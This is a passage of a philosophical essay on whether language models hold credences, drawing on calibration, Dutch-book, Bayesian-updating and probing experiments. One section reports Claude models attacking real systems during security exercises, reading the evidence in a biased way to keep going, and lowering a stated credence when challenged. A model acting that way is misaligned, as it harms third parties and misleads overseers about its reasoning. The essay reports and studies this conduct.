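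This result counts against the stated figures if we judge confidence by its accuracy. An interpretationist can count it in their favor, since a figure that predicts what the model will do is a good candidate for a credence even if it is a poor guide to the truth. But the stated figure may instead reflect a general readiness to answer. Varying the reward for a right answer would help to separate the two possibilities, because a credence should stay the same while the readiness changes.

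### Claude and the environment it called a simulation

All these experiments use short questions with stated stakes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a less controlled case, in which several Claude models took harmful actions against real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September the company withdrew this explanation and regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

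The original explanation was an ordinary ascription of belief: the model went ahead because it wanted to complete the exercise and thought that nothing outside the exercise could be harmed. This predicts that evidence that the environment is real should make it stop. Anthropic tested this by returning to earlier points in the record, changing the evidence and running the model again.

With Claude Mythos 5, the prediction mostly failed. At one point, stronger evidence that the environment was real led the model to write that it might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model always abandoned its original course only when a message stated outright that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way of doing the same thing.

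An interpreter can keep the ascription by attributing different desires to the model. Suppose the model's credence that the system was real was 0.8, and that it cared about success only if the system was simulated and about harm only if it was real. It would still go ahead if it cared less than a quarter as much about harm as about success, because the two balance at exactly a quarter ($0.8 \times 1/4 = 0.2 \times 1$). At a credence close to 1, it would stop. Anthropic calls this side of the behaviour recklessness.

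Other results are harder to explain in this way. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one item at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% of them that way. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing.

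Anthropic also suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model kept going mainly because it had already started. A reminder of which systems the exercise covered made the model stop 90% of the time when it came last in the text, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A rational agent would not need the reminder again after three turns. Someone who ascribes beliefs to the model could say that it had lost sight of the reminder, like Stich's astronaut with the asteroid, but momentum predicts the pattern without that extra assumption.

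Belief better explained the behaviour of an unreleased research model. The model had spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and had wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never if the name was fictitious. It stopped every time if Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never if the statement was that the environment was simulated.

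A rival account still helps explain how the research model reached its conclusion. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence it had gathered to be signs of a real system, while the model had judged only 31% that way in its original reasoning. When explicitly allowed to end the exercise if something had broken, it always did so within a few turns of losing its assigned target. Without that permission, it had a task to finish and no option to stop, which may have biased its reading of the evidence. This bias helps explain the model's belief, which in turn helps explain its actions.

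Mythos 5 also stated a credence, putting the chance that its target was real at 5%. The questioner pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. It then called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%, with no new evidence. Anthropic put similar follow-up questions to the model wherever it had admitted some chance of real harm. In 56% of these cases it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited what it was doing. An observer who ignored its stated figures and always predicted that it would carry on unchanged would have been right 93% of the time. Even a perfect description in terms of credences could have gained no more than 0.37 bits per case, on average, over a rule that gives carrying on a probability of 0.93.

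## Experiments on the coherence of model probabilities

Mythos 5 lowered its stated 5% chance that its target was real after a single challenge. This is a problem for anyone who wants to ascribe a credence of 0.05 to the model, because the ascription is meant to predict what the model will say and do elsewhere. If a follow-up question, a new wording or the negation of the original question produces an unrelated number, the original figure predicts little except the answer it came from.

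### Three rules for reading a credence

The difficulty already arises with a single question. Keeling and Street examine three rules for turning token probabilities into credences. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and finds these probabilities for the next token (the figures are invented):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 50% |
| "yes", "sure", "absolutely" and other ways of agreeing | 20% |
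| "No" and its equivalents | 10% |
| "probably" | 12% |
| "triangle", "Basingstoke" and other irrelevant tokens | 8% |

On the simple rule, the model's credence in a proposition $X$ is the probability of "Yes" after a prompt $s_X$ that asks whether $X$ is true:

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.5. But "sure" and "absolutely" mean the same as "Yes" here, and nothing justifies ignoring them. The additive rule therefore sums over the set $A$ of all affirmative tokens:

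$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid s_X)$$

The result is now 0.7. The irrelevant tokens defeat this rule, because they take up some of the probability. The same reasoning gives a credence of only 0.1 that Fincher did not direct the film, and 0.7 and 0.1 do not add up to 1. The normalised rule leaves the irrelevant tokens out by dividing by the total for affirmative tokens and denials, $D$:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in D} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

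The credence rises to 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Keeling and Street object that this rule treats "probably" like "triangle", although "probably" expresses a valid attitude to the question. Including "probably" in the calculation is hard because the token's 12% probability and the degree of confidence the word expresses are on separate scales.

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) defend a version of the normalised rule that also counts whole phrases, such as "I couldn't agree more". They leave out phrases like "I am quite sure that he did", which they analyse as agreement plus a comment on the speaker's state. If such comments helped determine the credence, it would be harder to check whether they matched it. That is a good reason to leave out "I am quite sure", but a bare "probably" contains no separate agreement to count.

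Even a perfect rule of this kind would have to favour one wording of a question. "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" means the same as the original question but can produce different token probabilities. Keeling and Street consider combining many wordings, but they would want an independent reason to think that the result reflects a model's credence.

An interpretationist can reply that the model's credence is the one assigned by whatever interpretation best fits all its answers and choices. Each read-out is part of the behaviour to be fitted, and none has to equal the credence. Smolin and Wilder's latent belief works this way, since each question has its own formula linking the belief to the answer. If a wording makes the model say "yes" too readily, the formula for that question changes and the credence stays the same. The read-outs can differ, but they have to be related closely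 enough for one credence to account for them all.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, mention a system that gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim is supported and 0.6 that it isn't. If the system treats these numbers as fair prices, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the claim is supported, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if it isn't. The system has then paid $1.30 and will get back $1 either way. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead of selling them.

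The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem to test AI systems. Unlike a test of calibration, this test doesn't require knowing what actually happened. A model that passes can't fail any other test of coherence on the same answers. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Anyone who ascribes beliefs to characters rather than to models will want the same restriction.

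Andrews also describes a test of beliefs and desires together, based on a theorem by the economists Echenique and Saito. In each round, the model spends a budget on securities that each pay out in only one state of the world, and the prices change between rounds. The model passes if and only if a single set of probabilities and a single utility function of a certain standard shape could explain all its purchases. Unlike Savage's theorem, this one needs only a finite list of purchases. Andrews knew of nobody who had tried the test on a language model.

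### Betting against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran the simpler test on 15 models. For 100 combinations of a stock and a date, they showed each model the stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, with one standard deviation as the boundary between small and large. They then asked, in separate sessions, about each of the 14 events that can be built from these ranges, such as "a small rise" or "anything but a large fall".

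They measured incoherence by the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The system that gave 0.7 and 0.6 would lose 15 cents per dollar. The same number measures how far an interpreter would have to adjust the stated probabilities to make them coherent. Lowering both by 0.15 gives 0.55 and 0.45, and no smaller adjustment would make them coherent.

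In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bookmaker who buys a third of a ticket on the fall and a third on the rise, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined event, makes about 1.1 cents whatever happens to the stock.

The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average profit of 0.002 per dollar, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 0.199. An interpreter would therefore have to adjust GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by up to about 0.2 percentage points in a typical case, and Mistral Small 3.2's by up to about 20. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

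GPT-OSS-120B's good result is weaker evidence that it has credences than it looks, because a program that counted how many of the 60 returns fell in each range would produce perfectly coherent forecasts. Giving the model those counts made its forecasts more coherent. Oddly, telling it to count the returns itself and start from the results made them much less coherent.

Irrelevant remarks had a similar effect. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes increased the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, in some cases by a factor of ten. The largest increases came from notes saying that the user had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, or felt optimistic about the stock. Even if someone treats optimism as slight evidence that the stock will rise, the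 probability of a fall should go down to match, and the increased incoherence means that it did not.

When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. If beliefs belong to conversations, each separate session has its own beliefs, and probabilities from different sessions can conflict without any session being incoherent.

This defence doesn't fit GPT-OSS-120B well. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it the same question in five separate sessions, all five answers were identical 95% of the time. The sessions agreed on nearly every question, unlike a group of people with different opinions, and the conflict arose between questions. A better explanation is that the model can make its forecasts fit together when it is given them side by side, but doesn't when it is given only one. A person filling in a table of percentages may also adjust the entries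 until they add up, without having had an exact credence in each row beforehand.

### A statement and its negation

Li and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In one set, for example, the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers asked separately whether the label was X and whether it was not X, which gave 480 pairs of answers. For Qwen they used both token probabilities, with a version of the normalised rule, and stated confidence. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1:

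| Read-out | Average sum | Average distance from 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.05 | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.74 | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated confidence | 1.05 | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen's token probabilities averaged 11% for the statement that the second sentence followed from the first and 42% for its negation. If these numbers were credences, Qwen would often disbelieve both a statement and its negation. Its stated confidence in the two tended to err the other way, summing to more than 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how the probability is read and not from the model's underlying judgment. This supports the interpretationist's refusal to identify credence with any single read-out.

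Some of the errors are also regular enough for an interpreter to correct, like those of a thermometer that always reads low. Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.38, although exactly one label in three was right. This excess accounts for most of its error on negations. Qwen's token probabilities were too low for all kinds of statement, but they ranked the labels much as Jev's did, with a correlation of 0.87.

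*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) had already predicted that problems with negation would expose language models to Dutch books. These problems are not universal. Li and colleagues tested Qwen with its reasoning turned off, and they cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

Passing such a test would not prove that a system has credences. Li and colleagues point out that a system could answer 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every negation. Its answers would be perfectly coherent but uninformative. The barometer could pass too if its dial had a second ring of numbers for the chance of a dry day, each equal to 100 minus the number beside it. The calibrated-instrument objection therefore applies to coherence as well, since an instrument without beliefs can be both calibrated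 and coherent.

A model can also pass a coherence test by being overconfident, since giving 100% to a false statement and 0% to its negation is coherent. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found almost perfect coherence in the largest, along with almost total confidence on most items.

### New evidence

Credences should also follow Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives. The new odds should equal the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a positive test is eight times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, a positive result changes the odds to 8 to 4, so the new probability should be about 67%. A researcher can ask the model for all of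 these numbers and check whether they agree, even if the model is wrong about the disease.

The results are mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pre-trained models followed the theorem more closely, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models combined evidence about whether a man or woman was a doctor or a nurse nearly as the theorem requires, and about as well as people had in an earlier study. But the order of the questions affected the models' answers more than the people's.

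*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports less favourable results. When models from several developers answered without reasoning first, they updated their probabilities inaccurately, both in a game of twenty questions and in an environment called ProteinWorld. The errors also made them worse at choosing informative experiments. As the experiments went on, the probability they gave to the true answer fell more than 30 percentage points below an ideal benchmark's. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) conclude that, in the words of their title, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*.

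An older experiment shows how hard such results can be to interpret. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now well out of date, questions accompanied by different kinds of evidence. These are GPT-3.5-turbo's results on science questions:

| Evidence | Average stated confidence | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% |
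| A correct explanation | 94% | 84% |
| An explanation with its facts reversed | 83% | 57% |
| An explanation of something else | 71% | 53% |

Kim and colleagues count the last row against the model, because irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged but lowered it more than false evidence did. But the reported confidence was in the model's own answer, which could change with the evidence. Someone misled into a different answer may be as sure of it as they were of the old one. The irrelevant evidence also made the model wrong more often, so some loss of confidence was appropriate. A better test would keep the proposition fixed and change only the evidence.

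### Missing credences or imperfect ones

These results could mean that the models have no credences and simply generate a new number for each prompt, or that they have imperfect credences, as people do. Yamin and colleagues note that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. We would still say that a voter has degrees of confidence if the chances she gives three candidates add up to 110%.

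Some evidence supports the comparison with people. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models departed from the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors. Psychologists have found that people's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about 1, while those for three or more alternatives add up to more than 1. Jev showed this pattern, with an average total of 1.14 for its three labels, but Qwen's token probabilities added up to only 0.71. People also tend to give an event a higher probability when someone spells out the ways it could happen, and neither model did this. Even a close resemblance would be ambiguous, because models learn from text written by people and might reproduce their errors.

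An interpretationist cares less about whether a model resembles people than about how well ascribing a single credence to it predicts its behaviour. If an interpreter has to adjust the model's forecasts by a fifth of a percentage point to make them coherent, ascribing a credence of 0.50 rather than 0.55 is informative. If the adjustment is 20 points, a stated 50% may be compatible with anything from 30% to 70%, and the interpreter can ascribe at most a rough sense of what is likely. Incoherence of this size makes a model less of a believer in the graded sense, which is different from making it less confident.

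Training can reduce the incoherence. Andrews recounts that in 2023 Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson trained language models on artificial texts and made their probabilities more coherent by training them further on their own output. Dragonevskiy trained models against an adversary that looked for profitable bets, which reduced their losses on negations about a hundredfold. Half of the models collapsed into uninformative answers until he added a penalty for bad calibration. The improvement carried over to a phrasing of negations that the models had not seen in training, so it would not be quite fair to compare this training to painting the second ring on the barometer.

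### Whether models ought to be coherent

Calling a model's credences imperfect assumes that they ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues call something irrational if it breaks norms of rationality that apply to it, and arational if those norms don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational. If someone painted the barometer's second ring incorrectly, the painter would be at fault and the barometer would still be arational.

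They argue that a merely pre-trained model is arational too. A belief is defective if it is false, but the model's internal states are defective only if they make it worse at predicting text. This would hold even if the model represented the world accurately, because the representation would be there to help it predict text. The text is also inconsistent, so a model would not need to be coherent to learn it well.

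Dragonevskiy makes the last point precise. Suppose that half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and that the first author wrote 60% of the formal passages and 40% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after a casual one. Both are correct as predictions of the text, because style is evidence about the author. But if a user treats them as credences in the claim, a bookmaker can buy a bet on it at 0.4 and sell the same bet back at 0.6. More data or a larger model will not remove this gap.

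Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can change a model's status. If developers reward truthful answers, truth becomes a standard for the internal states that produce those answers, and so those states may count as beliefs. They acknowledge the worry that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. James Joyce shows why credences should be coherent once truth is the standard. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower, and therefore better, Brier score whatever happens. The system that gave the claim 0.7 and its negation 0.6 scores 0.225 if the claim is supported and 0.325 if it isn't. With 0.55 and 0.45, it would score about 0.203 and 0.303.

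An interpretationist can reject the claim that a state becomes a belief by acquiring a purpose. On this view, a pre-trained model would have credences about the world if ascribing them predicted its behaviour well enough, whatever its developers had rewarded. The argument still helps to explain why coherence is so uneven. A chat assistant has had both kinds of training, so when it contradicts itself, the cause may be a failure of rationality or the successful reproduction of its training text. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell which without training models on text whose contradictions researchers control.

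They do not think norms for updating, such as Bayes' theorem, apply to language models yet. Evidence comes from observing the world or from other people, and in 2024 they found it unclear what would count as evidence for a model. That reason is now weaker for agents. A coding agent that runs a test and sees it fail has received something very much like evidence, and if it remains as confident as before that its fix worked, it seems fair to call it irrational.

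## Evidence from inside the models

Smolin and Wilder could predict many of a capable model's answers about a case from a single hidden number, which they inferred from its other answers. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look there for a state that predicts the model's answers in the same way.

An interpretationist doesn't need such a state to exist. Dennett would have grounds for ascribing a credence of 0.7 to a model if all its answers and choices fitted that credence, even if nobody found a corresponding state inside it.

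Dennett expects that we can infer a good deal about a system's insides from versatile behaviour. He says his test for belief looks shallow but "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". A strip of metal that bends as it warms is enough to run a thermostat, but a machine that discusses any subject can't rely on a list of prepared replies, because the possible conversations multiply too quickly. Looking inside can also improve predictions. If one state drives several kinds of choice, an interpreter has some reason to expect it to drive untested kinds too.

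Researchers also have a practical reason to look inside language models. An experimenter can encourage people to report their real credences by paying them according to their Brier scores. But as Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside a model, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain.

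### How a probe works

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual way of training a probe. Researchers collect statements that they can label as true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each statement through the model and record its activations, a list of thousands of numbers, at the last word in one of the later layers. Information in these models flows only forwards, so a judgement about the whole statement could not appear any earlier in the text. A linear probe then turns the activations $h$ into a number between 0 and 1:

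$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model does not change, and the probe never receives the text. Researchers then test the probe on new statements. *Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper by Bürger and colleagues, used this approach on the small model Llama-3-8B. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their probe distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

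When a probe can tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, this shows that the activations carry information about truth, but a barometer's pointer also carries information about rain. Percentages painted on the barometer's dial convert the pointer's position into a probability of rain, and a probe similarly converts activations into a probability that a statement is true. If the probe's probabilities are calibrated, the calibration may come from the probe's training rather than from the model.

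Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point with the example of a man who forecasts share prices from his uncle's tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the man reverses every tip and forecasts well. The man's forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't what the uncle believes, and the uncle doesn't use them when he buys shares.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser extent, and it could meet all four without representing degrees of confidence.

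A representation is accurate if it is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Some probes fail this requirement badly. Burns and colleagues had developed a way to train probes without labels, using pairs of a statement and its negation. Training rewards the probe if its two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on simple factual statements with Meta's LLaMA 30B, the probe for the last layer gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a "not" and 0.04 to statements with one. It had learned to detect negation, and although its outputs for each pair were nearly coherent, it was right only 55% of the time.

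This method also can't find credences. Suppose a model is 60% confident of a statement and 40% confident of its negation. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.16, the square of the smaller number, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 gets only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, however confident the model is.

Coherence means that the representation is consistent with logic and probability and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes with labels, following a method of Azaria and Mitchell. The probe for the last layer correctly classified 83% of a set of scientific facts and falsehoods, none of which had been in its training data. On negated versions of such statements, its accuracy was only 41%, which is below chance. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies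 to the training data raised this to 53%. Such a probe may classify both "the earth orbits the sun" and "the earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true.

A uniform representation of truth works the same way across subjects. Marks and Tegmark found evidence against uniformity in 2023. The direction that separated activations for true statements from those for false ones seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Without some uniformity, researchers couldn't use a probe on questions whose answers they don't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that requiring uniformity is partly for the interpreter's convenience. A model could track the truth piecemeal, and better techniques might find a uniform pattern that simple probes miss.

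The last criterion is that the model uses the representation to decide what to output, unlike the uncle, who does not use his nephew's forecasts. Researchers can test this by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes as it should. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that fail this test. The probes could read the confidence that Google's Gemma 3 27B was going to state from its activations at several points in the text, but altering the activations at some of those points did not change the confidence it stated.

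Use matters most for the calibrated-instrument objection, because accuracy and coherence leave too many possibilities open. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, such as being true and commonly believed, being true and easy to check online, or being accepted by scientists. These hardly differ from truth on the statements researchers can use, because researchers can label only statements with settled answers. They can't label "We are morally responsible for our choices". Checking for coherence doesn't solve the problem either. For any statement $x$ and any property $C$, such as being commonly believed,

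$$P(x \text{ and } C) + P(\text{not both } x \text{ and } C) = 1$$

so a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" can be as coherent as one that detects truth.

### Beliefs in attention heads

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activations that runs through a model's layers, and on single attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Large models were highly sensitive to truth, and steering the activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' later behaviour. When the training data covered diverse subjects, the probes found directions that were consistent across those subjects, which supports uniformity more strongly than Marks and Tegmark's result does. Coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes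 and by transferring probes between datasets, was only moderate. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays. Their steering results go further than showing that a probe is accurate, because they test whether the model's output depends on what the probe reads, whereas nothing in a barometer depends on the position of its pointer. But credences need more coherence than all-or-nothing beliefs do, because the probabilities have to be consistent with one another, and the models did less well on coherence.

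A probe that is wrong about the facts can still predict behaviour. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined when models retract incorrect answers, which they seldom do. Probes indicated that models tended to represent the answers they stood by as correct and the ones they retracted as incorrect, even when this was false. Steering this representation changed whether they retracted. An interpretationist should welcome this result, because false beliefs are supposed to guide behaviour just as true ones do.

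### True or false, or more and less confident?

A model could produce all of this evidence without having degrees of confidence. A probe trained on statements labelled true or false may output 0.7 for a new statement, but this could just mean that about 70% of the training statements with similar activations were true. The model itself might only roughly mark statements as "true" or "false".

The best evidence for something graded inside a model comes from Gemma. In the main experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, the prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence in that answer. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so Gemma's activations at the line break cannot depend on the request. Yet shifting those activations in the direction typical of high-confidence answers raised the confidence Gemma then stated,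 and shifting them the opposite way lowered it. The same intervention one token later had no effect.

The researchers then copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered Gemma's stated confidence in a high-confidence answer, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying activations between two high-confidence answers did not lower it. A probe at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on token probabilities. Gemma's stated confidence therefore doesn't seem to be made up only when someone asks for it, or to be based solely on token probabilities.

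The same state also affects whether Gemma detects its own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct. It endorsed 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Token probabilities did not help predict which wrong answers it would reject. Given one wrong answer that Gemma rejected and one that it endorsed, a probe at the line break identified which was which 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the best prediction from its earlier answers and stated confidence. When the researchers disrupted Gemma's access to its answer, restoring the activations at the line break helped it detect errors again.

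Abstention, or declining to answer, is a third behaviour that responds to steering. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's activations on 25 questions where its best answer was much more probable than abstaining with those on 25 where the gap was small. They then added or subtracted multiples of the average difference while Gemma responded to 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on 28% of them. The strongest steering towards confidence reduced this to 7%, and the strongest steering away from it increased it to 66.5%. Weaker steering produced rates in between.

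They attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how Gemma decides whether to abstain, given its confidence. The 67% figure is less impressive than it looks, because their measure of confidence is very close to the behaviour it is meant to explain. The measure includes the probability of the option to abstain, and Gemma abstains when that option is the most probable. They also chose the two groups of questions by how strongly Gemma favoured answering over abstaining. The steering may have made Gemma readier to answer without making it more confident that its answers were right.

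Bets could distinguish between the two possibilities. One question in the study asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and the right answer is Sugeno. If steering raises Gemma's credence in Sugeno, it should accept more bets on him and fewer against him. If steering only makes Gemma readier to commit, it should accept more bets of both kinds. Varying the stakes while holding the steering fixed would also apply Elliott's proposal for his robot to Gemma.

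*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that average stated confidence changed roughly in proportion to the strength of steering on several sets of questions. This fits a graded state but doesn't quite exclude a true/false tag, since stronger steering could flip the tag on more questions and so change the average smoothly.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looked for richer states than a tag. Models read long sequences of symbols from processes whose underlying state they could not observe. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each possible state and update the probabilities with every symbol. Linear probes could decode these whole distributions from the models' activations. The study also checked whether the activations merely reflected probabilities for the next symbol, but this was impossible to tell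 for one process because the two sets of probabilities carry equivalent information. The result supports graded states, though they concern where a sequence of symbols came from, and decoding them with a probe doesn't show that the model uses them.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* connects such states more closely to behaviour. It treats steering as a change in the model's prior probability for a concept, and the examples in a prompt as accumulating evidence. A single Bayesian formula predicts the model's behaviour well under both kinds of intervention. Credences should work this way, since a sceptic needs more evidence than a believer to reach the same conclusion. An interpretationist can count this as evidence that the model has credences, even if no separate part of it stores a number.

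### Would a full explanation replace credences?

An engineer doesn't need to talk about a thermostat's beliefs because only one state inside it matters, the bend in its metal strip, and that state does only one thing. Researchers might one day understand a language model just as well. Could they then stop talking about its credences?

Researchers can calculate any of a language model's outputs by running it, so in one sense they are already in the position of Dennett's Martians, who could predict human behavior from physics alone. Herrmann and Levinstein contrast this perfect access to the details with how little anyone knows about a model's overall method. Ascribing credences to a model helps people predict what it will do, and only a short account of that method could remove this advantage.

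Such an account might show that separate tricks produce a model's ratings, corrections and bets. Attributing a single credence to the model would then add little to what we could predict from a list of the tricks, and the model would resemble Bennett's creature with the tentacles. Kumaran and colleagues consider the route through the line break dominant in the cases they studied, but they note that many overlapping rules of thumb usually contribute to what a model does.

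Researchers might instead find a single state that rises and falls with the evidence and guides the model's ratings, corrections and bets. That finding would help explain how the model has credences, at least by an interpretationist's standards. Someone like Searle could accept every detail and still deny that the state is a credence. Keeling and Street, who doubt whether models have credences, would at least have a specific candidate to consider.

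The café owner's awning also has a single state that it weighs against costs, and ascribing a credence to it added nothing. But the awning's state depends only on air pressure, which an engineer can measure, while Gemma's depends on whatever it has learned about the question, which no short rule can describe. An interpreter can guess that Gemma will be more confident about the capital of France than about who won an engineering award in 2010, because its training text must have mentioned Paris far more often. An engineer who knew exactly how the state at the line break affects Gemma's ratings would still have to make the same guess or run the model.
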